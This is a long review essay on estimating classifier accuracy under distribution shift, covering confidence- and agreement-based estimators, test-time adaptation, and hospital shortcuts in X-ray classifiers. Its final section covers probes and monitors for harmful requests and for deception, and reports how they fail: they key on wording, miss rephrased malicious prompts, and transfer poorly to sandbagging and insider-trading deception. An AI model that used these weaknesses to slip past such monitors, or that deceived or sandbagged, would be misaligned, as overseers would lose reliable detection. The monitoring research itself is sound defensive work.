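ATC sets a threshold on held-out source data so that the share of answers above it equals the source accuracy. The share of new answers above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy. For example, suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 source images right, and 900 of its answers have a confidence above 0.7. The threshold is then 0.7. If 780 of 1,000 new answers are above it, the estimate is 78%. (The version in the table replaces confidence with entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes.)

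The method does not assume that every answer above the threshold is right. It needs the wrong answers above the threshold to be as numerous as the right answers below it:

| Images | Above, right | Above, wrong | Below, right | Below, wrong | Estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 850 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| New, balance holds | 720 | 60 | 60 | 160 | 78% | 78% |
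| New, more confident errors | 580 | 200 | 40 | 180 | 78% | 62% |

In the last row, the estimate is 16 points too high because the classifier is often confident when it is wrong. The operator sees 780 answers above the threshold in each of the two new datasets and cannot tell the datasets apart.

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this kind of failure in general. Without assumptions about the classifier, we can determine its accuracy on new data only if the source data, the new inputs and assumptions about the shift together determine P(y|x) for the new data. This matches the impossibility theorems for training without target labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an unchanged P(y|x) as the common assumption in performance estimation, and studies the harder case where the population changes and the data also become faulty.

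### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Two networks' rate of agreement on new inputs is also measurable without labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when networks' accuracies lie on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks do too, and that the two lines have nearly the same slope and offset. This gives a way to estimate accuracy:

1. Train several networks independently on the source data.
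2. Measure how often each pair agrees on held-out source inputs and on the new inputs.
3. Convert these rates to probits and fit the line Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
4. Put each network's source accuracy into the same formula to estimate its new accuracy.

For the re-collected CIFAR-10 images, the slope a was 0.857 and the intercept b was −0.205. A network with 95% source accuracy has a probit of 1.645, so its predicted probit on the new images is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to 88.6% accuracy. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%.

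A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, had an average error of 1.1 points on those images and 1.3 on satellite images. On tissue slides from a new hospital, the error was 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for ATC. The agreement rates for the tissue slides did not lie on a line (R² was 0.23, against 0.997 for CIFAR-10), which gives the operator a partial warning that the estimate may be inaccurate.

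That check relies on a regularity that Baek and colleagues observed but did not prove. The check also misses the same kind of concept shift, because the networks still agree exactly as often as before.

### How the estimators compare

*ODP-Bench*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, tested ten estimators on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. The estimators use signals such as confidence, agreement, the stability of answers when images are altered, and the spread of predictions over the classes. The benchmark measures rank correlation, which is 1 if an estimator ranks the models correctly by accuracy and −1 if it reverses the order. It counts an estimator as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeds 0.7. COTT, in the fourth column, compares the predicted classes with the class proportions in the source.

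| New data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective estimators, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4 |
| ImageNetV2 (re-collected) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| Wildlife, other cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
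| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The researchers conclude that most current estimators do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. The averages support this, with large exceptions in both directions. Only four estimators were effective on corrupted ImageNet photographs, while nine were effective on NICO++, where the researchers think the inputs change much more than P(y|x) does.

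Overconfidence may explain why the estimators fail on groups that contradict a spurious correlation. For example, networks trained by ERM on CelebA often label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, so their confidence is misleading where their accuracy is lowest. COTT probably fails partly because of the test's design. The worst group in Waterbirds contains only one class, so even a network that labels every image correctly will predict an unusual mix of classes and get a low estimate of its accuracy.

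A good rank correlation is also not enough for most operators. It helps them choose between models, but an estimator could rank every model correctly and still overestimate all their accuracies by 20 points.

### A diagnostic that uses only source data

In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) looked for signs of robustness in how a network arranges its source images. For each class, they linked images whose internal representations were close neighbours. They measured the graph's complexity and its curvature, which is higher when linked images have similar neighbours. Across saved versions of a network trained on CIFAR-10, lower complexity went with higher accuracy on shifted images (a rank correlation of −0.88), as did higher curvature (0.68).

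The average size of the representations, a much simpler measure, had a correlation of −0.91. Choosing the version with the lowest complexity gave the best available accuracy, 89.8%. However, that version came from epoch 199, apparently the end of training, so always keeping the last version would have worked as well. Selecting by a score that combined complexity and curvature gave a version with 86.3% accuracy.

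Hazratian and Zia intend that score for ranking versions from the same training run, not for predicting accuracy. The diagnostic never uses the new inputs, so it gives the same result whether or not they have changed, and an operator cannot use it to detect a recent drop in accuracy.

*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues, 2025) measures robustness as the consistency of a classifier's outputs between original and shifted inputs. By this definition, a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust.

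### Adapting the classifier to unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation changes the classifier itself as new inputs arrive. The best-known method, Tent, works on networks with normalisation layers, which subtract a feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation, multiply by a learned scale and add a learned shift. For each batch of B new inputs, Tent recalculates the means and standard deviations, then adjusts only the scales and shifts to reduce the average entropy:

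L = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σ_c p(c|xᵢ) ln p(c|xᵢ)

With two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, while 90% and 10% have 0.33. Reducing the loss therefore makes the predictions more confident. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives the usual reason for doing this: many shifts lower a classifier's confidence without changing its chosen class, so sharpening its predictions reinforces correct answers.

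Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested Tent on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. They also tested a version that only recalculates the means and standard deviations:

| Severity | No adaptation | Recalculated statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
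| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, but recalculating the normalization statistics alone gave 12.2 of them, so training the network to make more confident predictions added only 1.1 points. Tent did slightly worse than no adaptation in 6 of the 75 conditions, all of them mild, such as a small change in brightness. The study covers one network and one benchmark.

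Test-time adaptation works less well under natural shifts. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, tested eight methods on three labelled face datasets. One of them, SHOT, trains the network on its own predicted labels and favours predictions that cover all the classes.

| Training data → new data | No adaptation | Tent | SHOT |
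|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet → RAF-DB | 72.2% | 74.8% | 70.5% |
| FERPlus → RAF-DB | 81.0% | 80.4% | 67.1% |
| RAF-DB → AffectNet | 49.5% | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| FERPlus → AffectNet | 41.8% | 39.7% | 53.2% |

Tent gained an average of only 0.6 points across all nine tests on an unfamiliar collection. The networks in these tests use normalisation that has no batch statistics to recalculate, which may partly explain the contrast with CIFAR-10. SHOT gained 11 points in one case and lost 14 in another, and an operator without labels would not know which to expect. Turnbull and colleagues attribute Tent's losses on AffectNet, which has noisy labels, to Tent reinforcing wrong predictions.

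Tent's loss doesn't depend on the correct answer. If a classifier gives a healthy patient's X-ray a 60% probability of pneumonia, lowering the entropy of that prediction raises the probability further. A classifier that gives every input the same answer with complete certainty has a loss of zero, the minimum. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes how networks reach this state. Under a distribution shift, the representations of different classes merge and one class starts to dominate the predictions. Each update then compresses the merged group further, which strengthens the bias toward the dominant class.

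Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no such collapse over 256 batches. However, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) points out that good results often come from mild tests, where each batch has one type of shift and a random mix of classes. A hospital ward or a camera trap may instead supply long runs of similar cases.

Some methods adapt only to confident predictions, but *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that confident errors pass this filter and that severe shifts leave few confident predictions to learn from. It proposes lowering the model's confidence in predictions that are probably wrong, which requires a way to identify them.

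Adaptation also interferes with monitoring. Tent raises confidence whether or not accuracy improves, so a confidence threshold set before adaptation no longer gives a reliable estimate of accuracy. An operator who uses both should monitor with an unadapted copy of the classifier, and compare the two versions on a small random sample of labelled inputs before relying on the adapted one.

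## Classifiers for medical images

Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so portable images tend to show sicker people. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. A classifier that learns to look for the tube may miss patients who have just reached the emergency department and do not have one yet. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe both problems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They also measured what happens when a disease is much more common at one hospital than at another, so that any sign of where an image comes from helps to predict the diagnosis.

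### A pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana for testing. The three collections contained 158,323 images. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

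| Training data | New images, same source | The other hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The drops in performance between NIH and Mount Sinai are statistically significant. The drops on Indiana images for models trained on either hospital alone are not, but only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

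The classifier trained on both hospitals looks far better than the others, but its AUC was only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The 0.931 depends on comparisons between patients at different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. As a result, 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. These are its results on random pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without:

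| Source of the pair | Share of pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia from Mount Sinai, other from NIH | 73% | Right |
| Both from the same hospital | 25% | Tie (counts as half) |
| Pneumonia from NIH, other from Mount Sinai | 2% | Wrong |

The rule's AUC is therefore about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images. With the threshold set to detect at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the classifier trained on both hospitals correctly labeled 71% of the images without pneumonia in the combined test, but only 23% in Indiana. It still had the highest AUC in Indiana, so the extra training data may have helped, although the margins of error overlap.

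The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. They divided each image into 49 regions. In NIH X-rays, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side. Another network identified without error whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The researchers did not know why until they looked through the images and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

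A network that can recognise the hospital does not necessarily use it to diagnose pneumonia. Zech and colleagues therefore built five datasets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
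| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifiers scored on the combined test, but they did no better in Indiana. This is good evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut. It is less certain whether the shortcut also made them worse in Indiana, because the margins of error there are about nine points either way.

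Some of the drop in performance between hospitals in the study may come from concept shift rather than shortcuts. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other sites.

### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 images

Many early COVID-19 classifiers could use an even stronger shortcut. Their developers took images of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up with 408 COVID-19 images from publications and websites and 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic. For comparison, they built a second dataset from two collections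 in the same region of Spain.

The classifiers trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it, but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Classifiers trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other dataset, so taking both collections from one region did not solve the problem. Simpler models had the same weakness. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is a less likely explanation.

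Saliency maps often highlighted the left and right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. Such maps can highlight a tag that a classifier ignores, as Adebayo and colleagues found, so DeGrave and colleagues also edited images. They swapped the markers between an image of a COVID-19 patient and an image of someone without the disease. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient and rose about a million-fold for the other person. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches, none had a larger effect on the patient's image, and four had a larger effect on the other person's. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These results show that the shortcuts can change the classifier's answer, but they come from individual images and don't measure how often this happens.

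The researchers also trained a network to make images of one class look like the other. It changed the markers and borders, but it also changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from signs of COVID-19. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the lost half. The researchers found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and that patients' positions differed between the classes similarly in both datasets. A classifier could therefore use such clues and still pass an external test, but the researchers did not measure how much their classifiers gained from them.

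Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each detect one image property, and checked whether the networks' outputs differed between COVID-19 images and others. Sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that the networks were not designed to detect.

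### Recognising the scanner

Even machines of the same model can leave recognisable traces in their images. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) compared four machines of one model used for photoacoustic imaging, which sends pulses of laser light into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. The machines differed in laser energy, sensor noise and faulty sensors.

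They then used images from two of the machines, of 153 patients with peripheral artery disease and 142 healthy people. After they corrected the visible differences, a network still identified the machine with an AUC of 1.0, and with an AUC of 0.98 from a patch of tissue three millimetres wide. The disease was much harder to recognise, with an AUC of about 0.77.

Bender and colleagues varied the correlation between machine and disease in the training data to see when this matters. If both machines and both groups of people are equally common, a correlation of 0.5 means that one machine supplies 75% of the patients and 25% of the healthy people. A classifier trained on such data did well when the correlation in the test data was the same or stronger, but its AUC fell steadily as the test correlation weakened and then reversed. It tended to classify people as ill if their images came from one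 machine and healthy if they came from the other. Some bias was already visible at a training correlation of 0.25, and at 1 the predictions depended only on the machine.

When the training data had no correlation, the classifier was about equally accurate on both machines. Its early layers still encoded which machine had produced the image, but this had little effect on its answers. The machines were different versions of the same model, so two machines of the same version might be harder to tell apart.

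Bender and colleagues distinguish an attribute's detectability (how well a network can recognise it in the image) from its utility (how well it predicts the diagnosis in the training data). An attribute needs both to act as a shortcut. G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing), a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), checks a dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026), the attributes with the highest risk in a test on medical images were the image's height and width and the year of collection. In a test on health records, clinical specialty was a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

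The article also describes a skin-cancer classifier that gave 40% more false positives when clinicians had drawn on the skin. An audit of attributes would find such a problem only if someone had recorded which images contained markings.

### How much accuracy classifiers lose at new hospitals

Performance usually falls less than it did in the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), a systematic review, found 77 studies that allowed performance at the original institution to be compared with performance at another. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Another review, cited in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022), found that 80% of algorithms did worse on external data and 24% had a drop of more than 10%.

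More recent results also vary. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) pooled studies that predict from scans whether treatment will eliminate a tumour. Yesil (2026), in *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often*, summarises a meta-analysis of 39 studies on brain tumours, most of which aimed to distinguish glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, from cancer that has spread there. *Radiomics-based differentiation between glioblastoma and primary central nervous system lymphoma* (2026) tested its own classifiers on 543 patients. Two other reviews list results from individual studies: *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), on an eye cancer, and *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026).

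| Task | Measure | Original source | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophageal cancer, response to treatment (pooled) | Sensitivity | 77% | 73% |
| Glioblastoma or metastasis (pooled) | Sensitivity | 88.9% | 83.8% |
| Glioblastoma or lymphoma, best MRI model | AUC | 0.963 | 0.907 |
| Eye tumours, image-based model | AUC | 0.864 | 0.931 |
| Parkinson's disease from MRI | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% |

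Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a classifier finds. Many studies have no external test, so the two columns cover different sets of classifiers, and the pooled figures are only a rough guide to what one classifier would lose. For oesophageal cancer, the external sensitivity could plausibly be from 61% to 81%, so the four-point difference may be due to chance. The same review found that AUCs on external data fell between 2019 and 2026, while those on internal data rose slightly. Newer classifiers may be less robust, or researchers may have started to use harder tests.

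Some image classifiers stayed accurate on external data. The eye-cancer review found three studies with external tests, and in all of them the AUC stayed about the same or rose. One rise, from 0.864 to 0.931, doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier works better at the new hospital. The review suggests that it may reflect a difference between the groups of patients. In the Parkinson's review, both imaging classifiers with reported external results remained accurate, one of them on a different scanner. Classifiers of speech and handwriting did worse. The AUC of one speech classifier fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups of speakers, and the balanced accuracy of a handwriting classifier fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages absent from its training data.

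Special training methods have helped only modestly with unfamiliar scanners. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) reports a comparison of six such methods with ordinary training. In grading prostate cancer on MRI scans, the best method raised the average AUC on unseen sources from 0.613 to 0.678. This gain is larger than any in the original DomainBed averages, but the classifier is still too inaccurate to rely on by itself.

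### What a fair external test needs

An external test needs enough patients with the disease, however many images it contains. *Radiomics-guided multimodal MRI fusion framework for non-enhanced glioblastoma noninvasive identification* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.935 on internal data and 0.969 at another centre, but the second figure comes from only 12 patients. If a classifier gets 11 of 12 patients right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 62% to almost 100%. Zech and colleagues tested on 3,807 images from Indiana, but so few showed pneumonia that their best classifier's AUC had a margin of error of seven points either way.

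Test patients with and without the disease should come from the same hospitals, machines and period, and the labels should follow the same definition as in training. Otherwise the test itself can contain a shortcut. Where machine and diagnosis are correlated, researchers can report sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) for each machine, or repeat the test with different correlations, as Bender and colleagues did. Testing at several outside hospitals is better than testing at one, but even a good average can hide a group for which classifiers that are better overall do worse, as in the chest X-rays selected with OODSelect.

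The test should also use the decision threshold that the hospital will use. Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set, which a new hospital cannot do without labels. AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on the ranking of patients. For example, one eye-cancer classifier kept its AUC at a new site although its probabilities were poorly calibrated there.

The law covers some of these points in general terms. The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep gathering evidence about a device's performance while hospitals use it. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to suit the place and setting where people will use it, but this requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. In the United States, a 2022 law lets manufacturers agree on future changes to a device with the FDA in advance, which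 can make it easier to update a classifier whose accuracy has fallen. None of these laws specifies how many outside hospitals a test must include or how much loss of accuracy is acceptable.

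## Classifiers that monitor and score language models

Developers of language models want to detect when a model deceives its user, but confirmed deception is rare. They therefore usually train classifiers on staged examples, in which someone has told a model to lie or to play a dishonest character. The classifier then has to recognise deception that nobody staged. Developers often have no real cases on which to test this, whereas a hospital can test a pneumonia classifier on patients who have pneumonia.

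A deception detector is one kind of monitor, a classifier that checks requests or answers while people use a model. Some monitors are separate language models that read the text. Running them on every message takes a lot of computation, and most messages are harmless. A linear probe needs much less because it uses activations that the monitored model already calculates. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that use both, in which a probe checks every message and passes uncertain cases to a larger model. The paper's own method extends the probe with products of activations, which it calculates only when the linear part is uncertain. The extended probe was up to 10% more accurate than a linear one on some categories of harmful prompt, but the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts.

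A reward model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. It scores a language model's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. As the language model changes, it can soon write answers unlike any in those pairs.

### Which of two coinciding features wins

Suppose every training example of one class is Spanish text with computer code, and every example of the other is English prose. A classifier could use either the language or the code to determine the label. In 2026, researchers used pairs of features like these to measure which features of a text a classifier relies on more. They defined 37 features, including writing in capitals and lying, and found 663 pairs for which they could write all four combinations. Each pair gave two contests, such as one where Spanish went with code in training and one where English did. All 1,326 contests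 used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model.

One language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each had the intended features. Both classes covered the same topics. The researchers then trained classifiers, mainly by either fine-tuning the whole model to answer "X" or "Y" or fitting a linear probe to the activations averaged over the passage. They tested the classifiers on the two combinations missing from training, such as Spanish prose and English code.

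The margin of a contest is the average log-odds in favour of one feature over the other on these test passages. The researchers gave each feature a strength s, chosen so that

margin(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. Suppose language has a strength of 8, code 5 and lying 1 (these numbers are invented). Language is then 3 points above code, which gives it odds of about 20 to 1, and 7 points above lying, which gives it odds of about 1,100 to 1.

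To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The order was also consistent, in that when A beat B and B beat C, A beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

Language and the replacement of letters with digits throughout a text were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the lies in the training data were emotional and the true statements were neutral. The classifier grouped an unemotional passage about tides driven by underground clockwork engines with the true statements, although every sentence in it was false.

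For probes, some algebra explains the ranking. Suppose feature A adds a vector a to the average activation when it is present and subtracts it when it is absent, and B does the same with b. The training classes then have averages of a + b and −a − b, so a strongly regularised probe points roughly along a + b. A test passage with A but not B gets a score of

(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations further. Making every sentence a blatant lie barely changed the result for probes. Across all features that could be intensified, exaggeration moved the margin by 0.22 on average for probes and 3.7 for fine-tuning. For comparison, clear wins for probes had margins of 5 to 20.

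Naming the intended feature in the prompt helped fine-tuned classifiers in most cases, and on a 27-billion-parameter model it worked even for lying. Naming the feature hardly affected the probes, because the activations over the passage stayed almost the same. Adding training examples of a third combination, labelled by the intended feature, was more effective for both classifiers and probes. It corrected the answers on the fourth combination in 69% of cases, but failed when the unwanted feature was stronger by more than about 12.7. Most of those failures involved lying and similar behaviours.

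AI tools carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and they put the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. They are most concerned about the machine-written passages, because they checked only some of them. The ranking for probes was almost identical on four other language models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of Qwen3-1.7B. However, this comparison would not reveal a fault in the passages if all the models received the same ones.

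### Probes for harmful requests

Ordinary datasets contain coinciding features too, though nobody planned them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious requests from harmless ones. These are the accuracies of probes trained on harmless instructions from one collection (Alpaca) and malicious questions from another (ForbiddenQuestions):

| Language model | Held-out, same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
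|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.8% | 90.6% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.4% | 94.8% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

The probe on the largest Llama model flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 0.5% of the malicious HarmBench ones, so a different threshold would probably not have helped. The probe likely failed because the malicious training prompts were questions and the harmless ones were instructions, while HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. With another malicious training set, the probes flagged more of the HarmBench prompts, but at most 30.5%.

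A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on held-out prompts. To check whether the probes relied on wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B trained on AdvBench still flagged 79% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the share fell to 4%. Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40–80% of safe prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

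Better training data can weaken the link between words and labels. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the same alarming words appear in safe and unsafe requests. The second test used OR-Bench, a collection from other authors that includes harmless prompts designed to sound harmful:

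| Classifier | AUC, new kinds of XSTest prompt | AUC, OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes clearly use more than the words. On OR-Bench, their advantage over the text-only classifier varies from 0.03 to 0.20. They flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts there and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so their main weakness is the request that merely sounds dangerous. (The labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process, which may sometimes be wrong.)

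How much this matters depends on how common such requests are. Suppose that of 10,000 requests, 100 are toxic, 500 are harmless but alarming, and the rest are ordinary. A probe that flags 70%, 35% and 1% of these groups, respectively, flags 339 requests, of which only 70 (21%) are toxic. A larger model could check those 339 with modest compute, but the 30 toxic requests that the probe missed would never reach it.

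Thresholds transferred poorly to new datasets and language models. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19–34% of toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Probes trained on a base model kept almost the same AUC on XSTest when applied to its fine-tuned successors. But on successors trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, the old threshold flagged 38–68% of the harmless but alarming prompts. Developers who update a language model can therefore keep the probe but should set its threshold again.

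Another way to improve a probe is to change what the language model is doing when the probe reads its activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after each request and applied the probe at the end of it. They trained on all but one of 13 datasets and tested on the one left out. These are the average changes in AUC, in hundredths, over the nine datasets with malicious prompts:

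| Instruction after the request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B, with no definition | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a classification helped, but specifying what to classify added little to how well the probes ranked requests. Specifying the task did help the probes catch more malicious requests when the threshold allowed only 1% false alarms. The wording also matters, since asking Llama to classify requests by length lowered the AUC by 1.6.

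This result and the finding that prompts hardly affect probes don't necessarily conflict, because the probes were applied at different positions. In the feature-strength experiments, the instruction came before the passage and the probe averaged over the passage. David and Fomin applied theirs where the model was about to answer. The feature-strength experiments also included probes at that position, and their ranking of features was much closer to that of fine-tuned classifiers. In both studies, naming the intended feature did little for a probe's ranking of texts.

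In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found similar weaknesses in probes that detect cyberattack requests. Existing designs generalised especially poorly from short inputs to long ones. New designs solved that problem, but wider generalisation also required varied training data. Pairing probes with prompted language models gave the best accuracy while using little computation. The company used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini, its language model for the public.

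### Probes for deception

Developers can collect many harmful requests written by people, but deception probes rely more on staged examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with honest and deceptive answers from role-playing scenarios. The probe's AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

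The activations contained enough information to do better. Yoo and Skapars found the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions in which those activations varied most. Probes trained on the new situations using only these components reached AUCs between 0.87 and 0.95. Even a probe trained on role-play alone did well if it used the right 7 to 15 components, but choosing them required labels from the new situation.

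To choose without such labels, the researchers showed a language model the role-play answers at either end of each component. It described the contrast and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 components with the highest rating in two runs:

| Test | All activations | 19 chosen components | Best components, chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, harder test | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
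| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The choice closed 78% of the gap on the first test and 25% on the second. The remaining test had too little room for improvement to be informative. The original probe relied most on components that mostly did not transfer, which is consistent with it having learned features of the role-play. However, these results come from one language model and one training set. The researchers also removed answers whose honesty was ambiguous, which a working monitor would have to judge.

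Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for useful directions in a language model's activations before using any deception dataset. They had the model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and answer the same questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions in which these averages differed. A probe then used only an answer's position along the first three directions.

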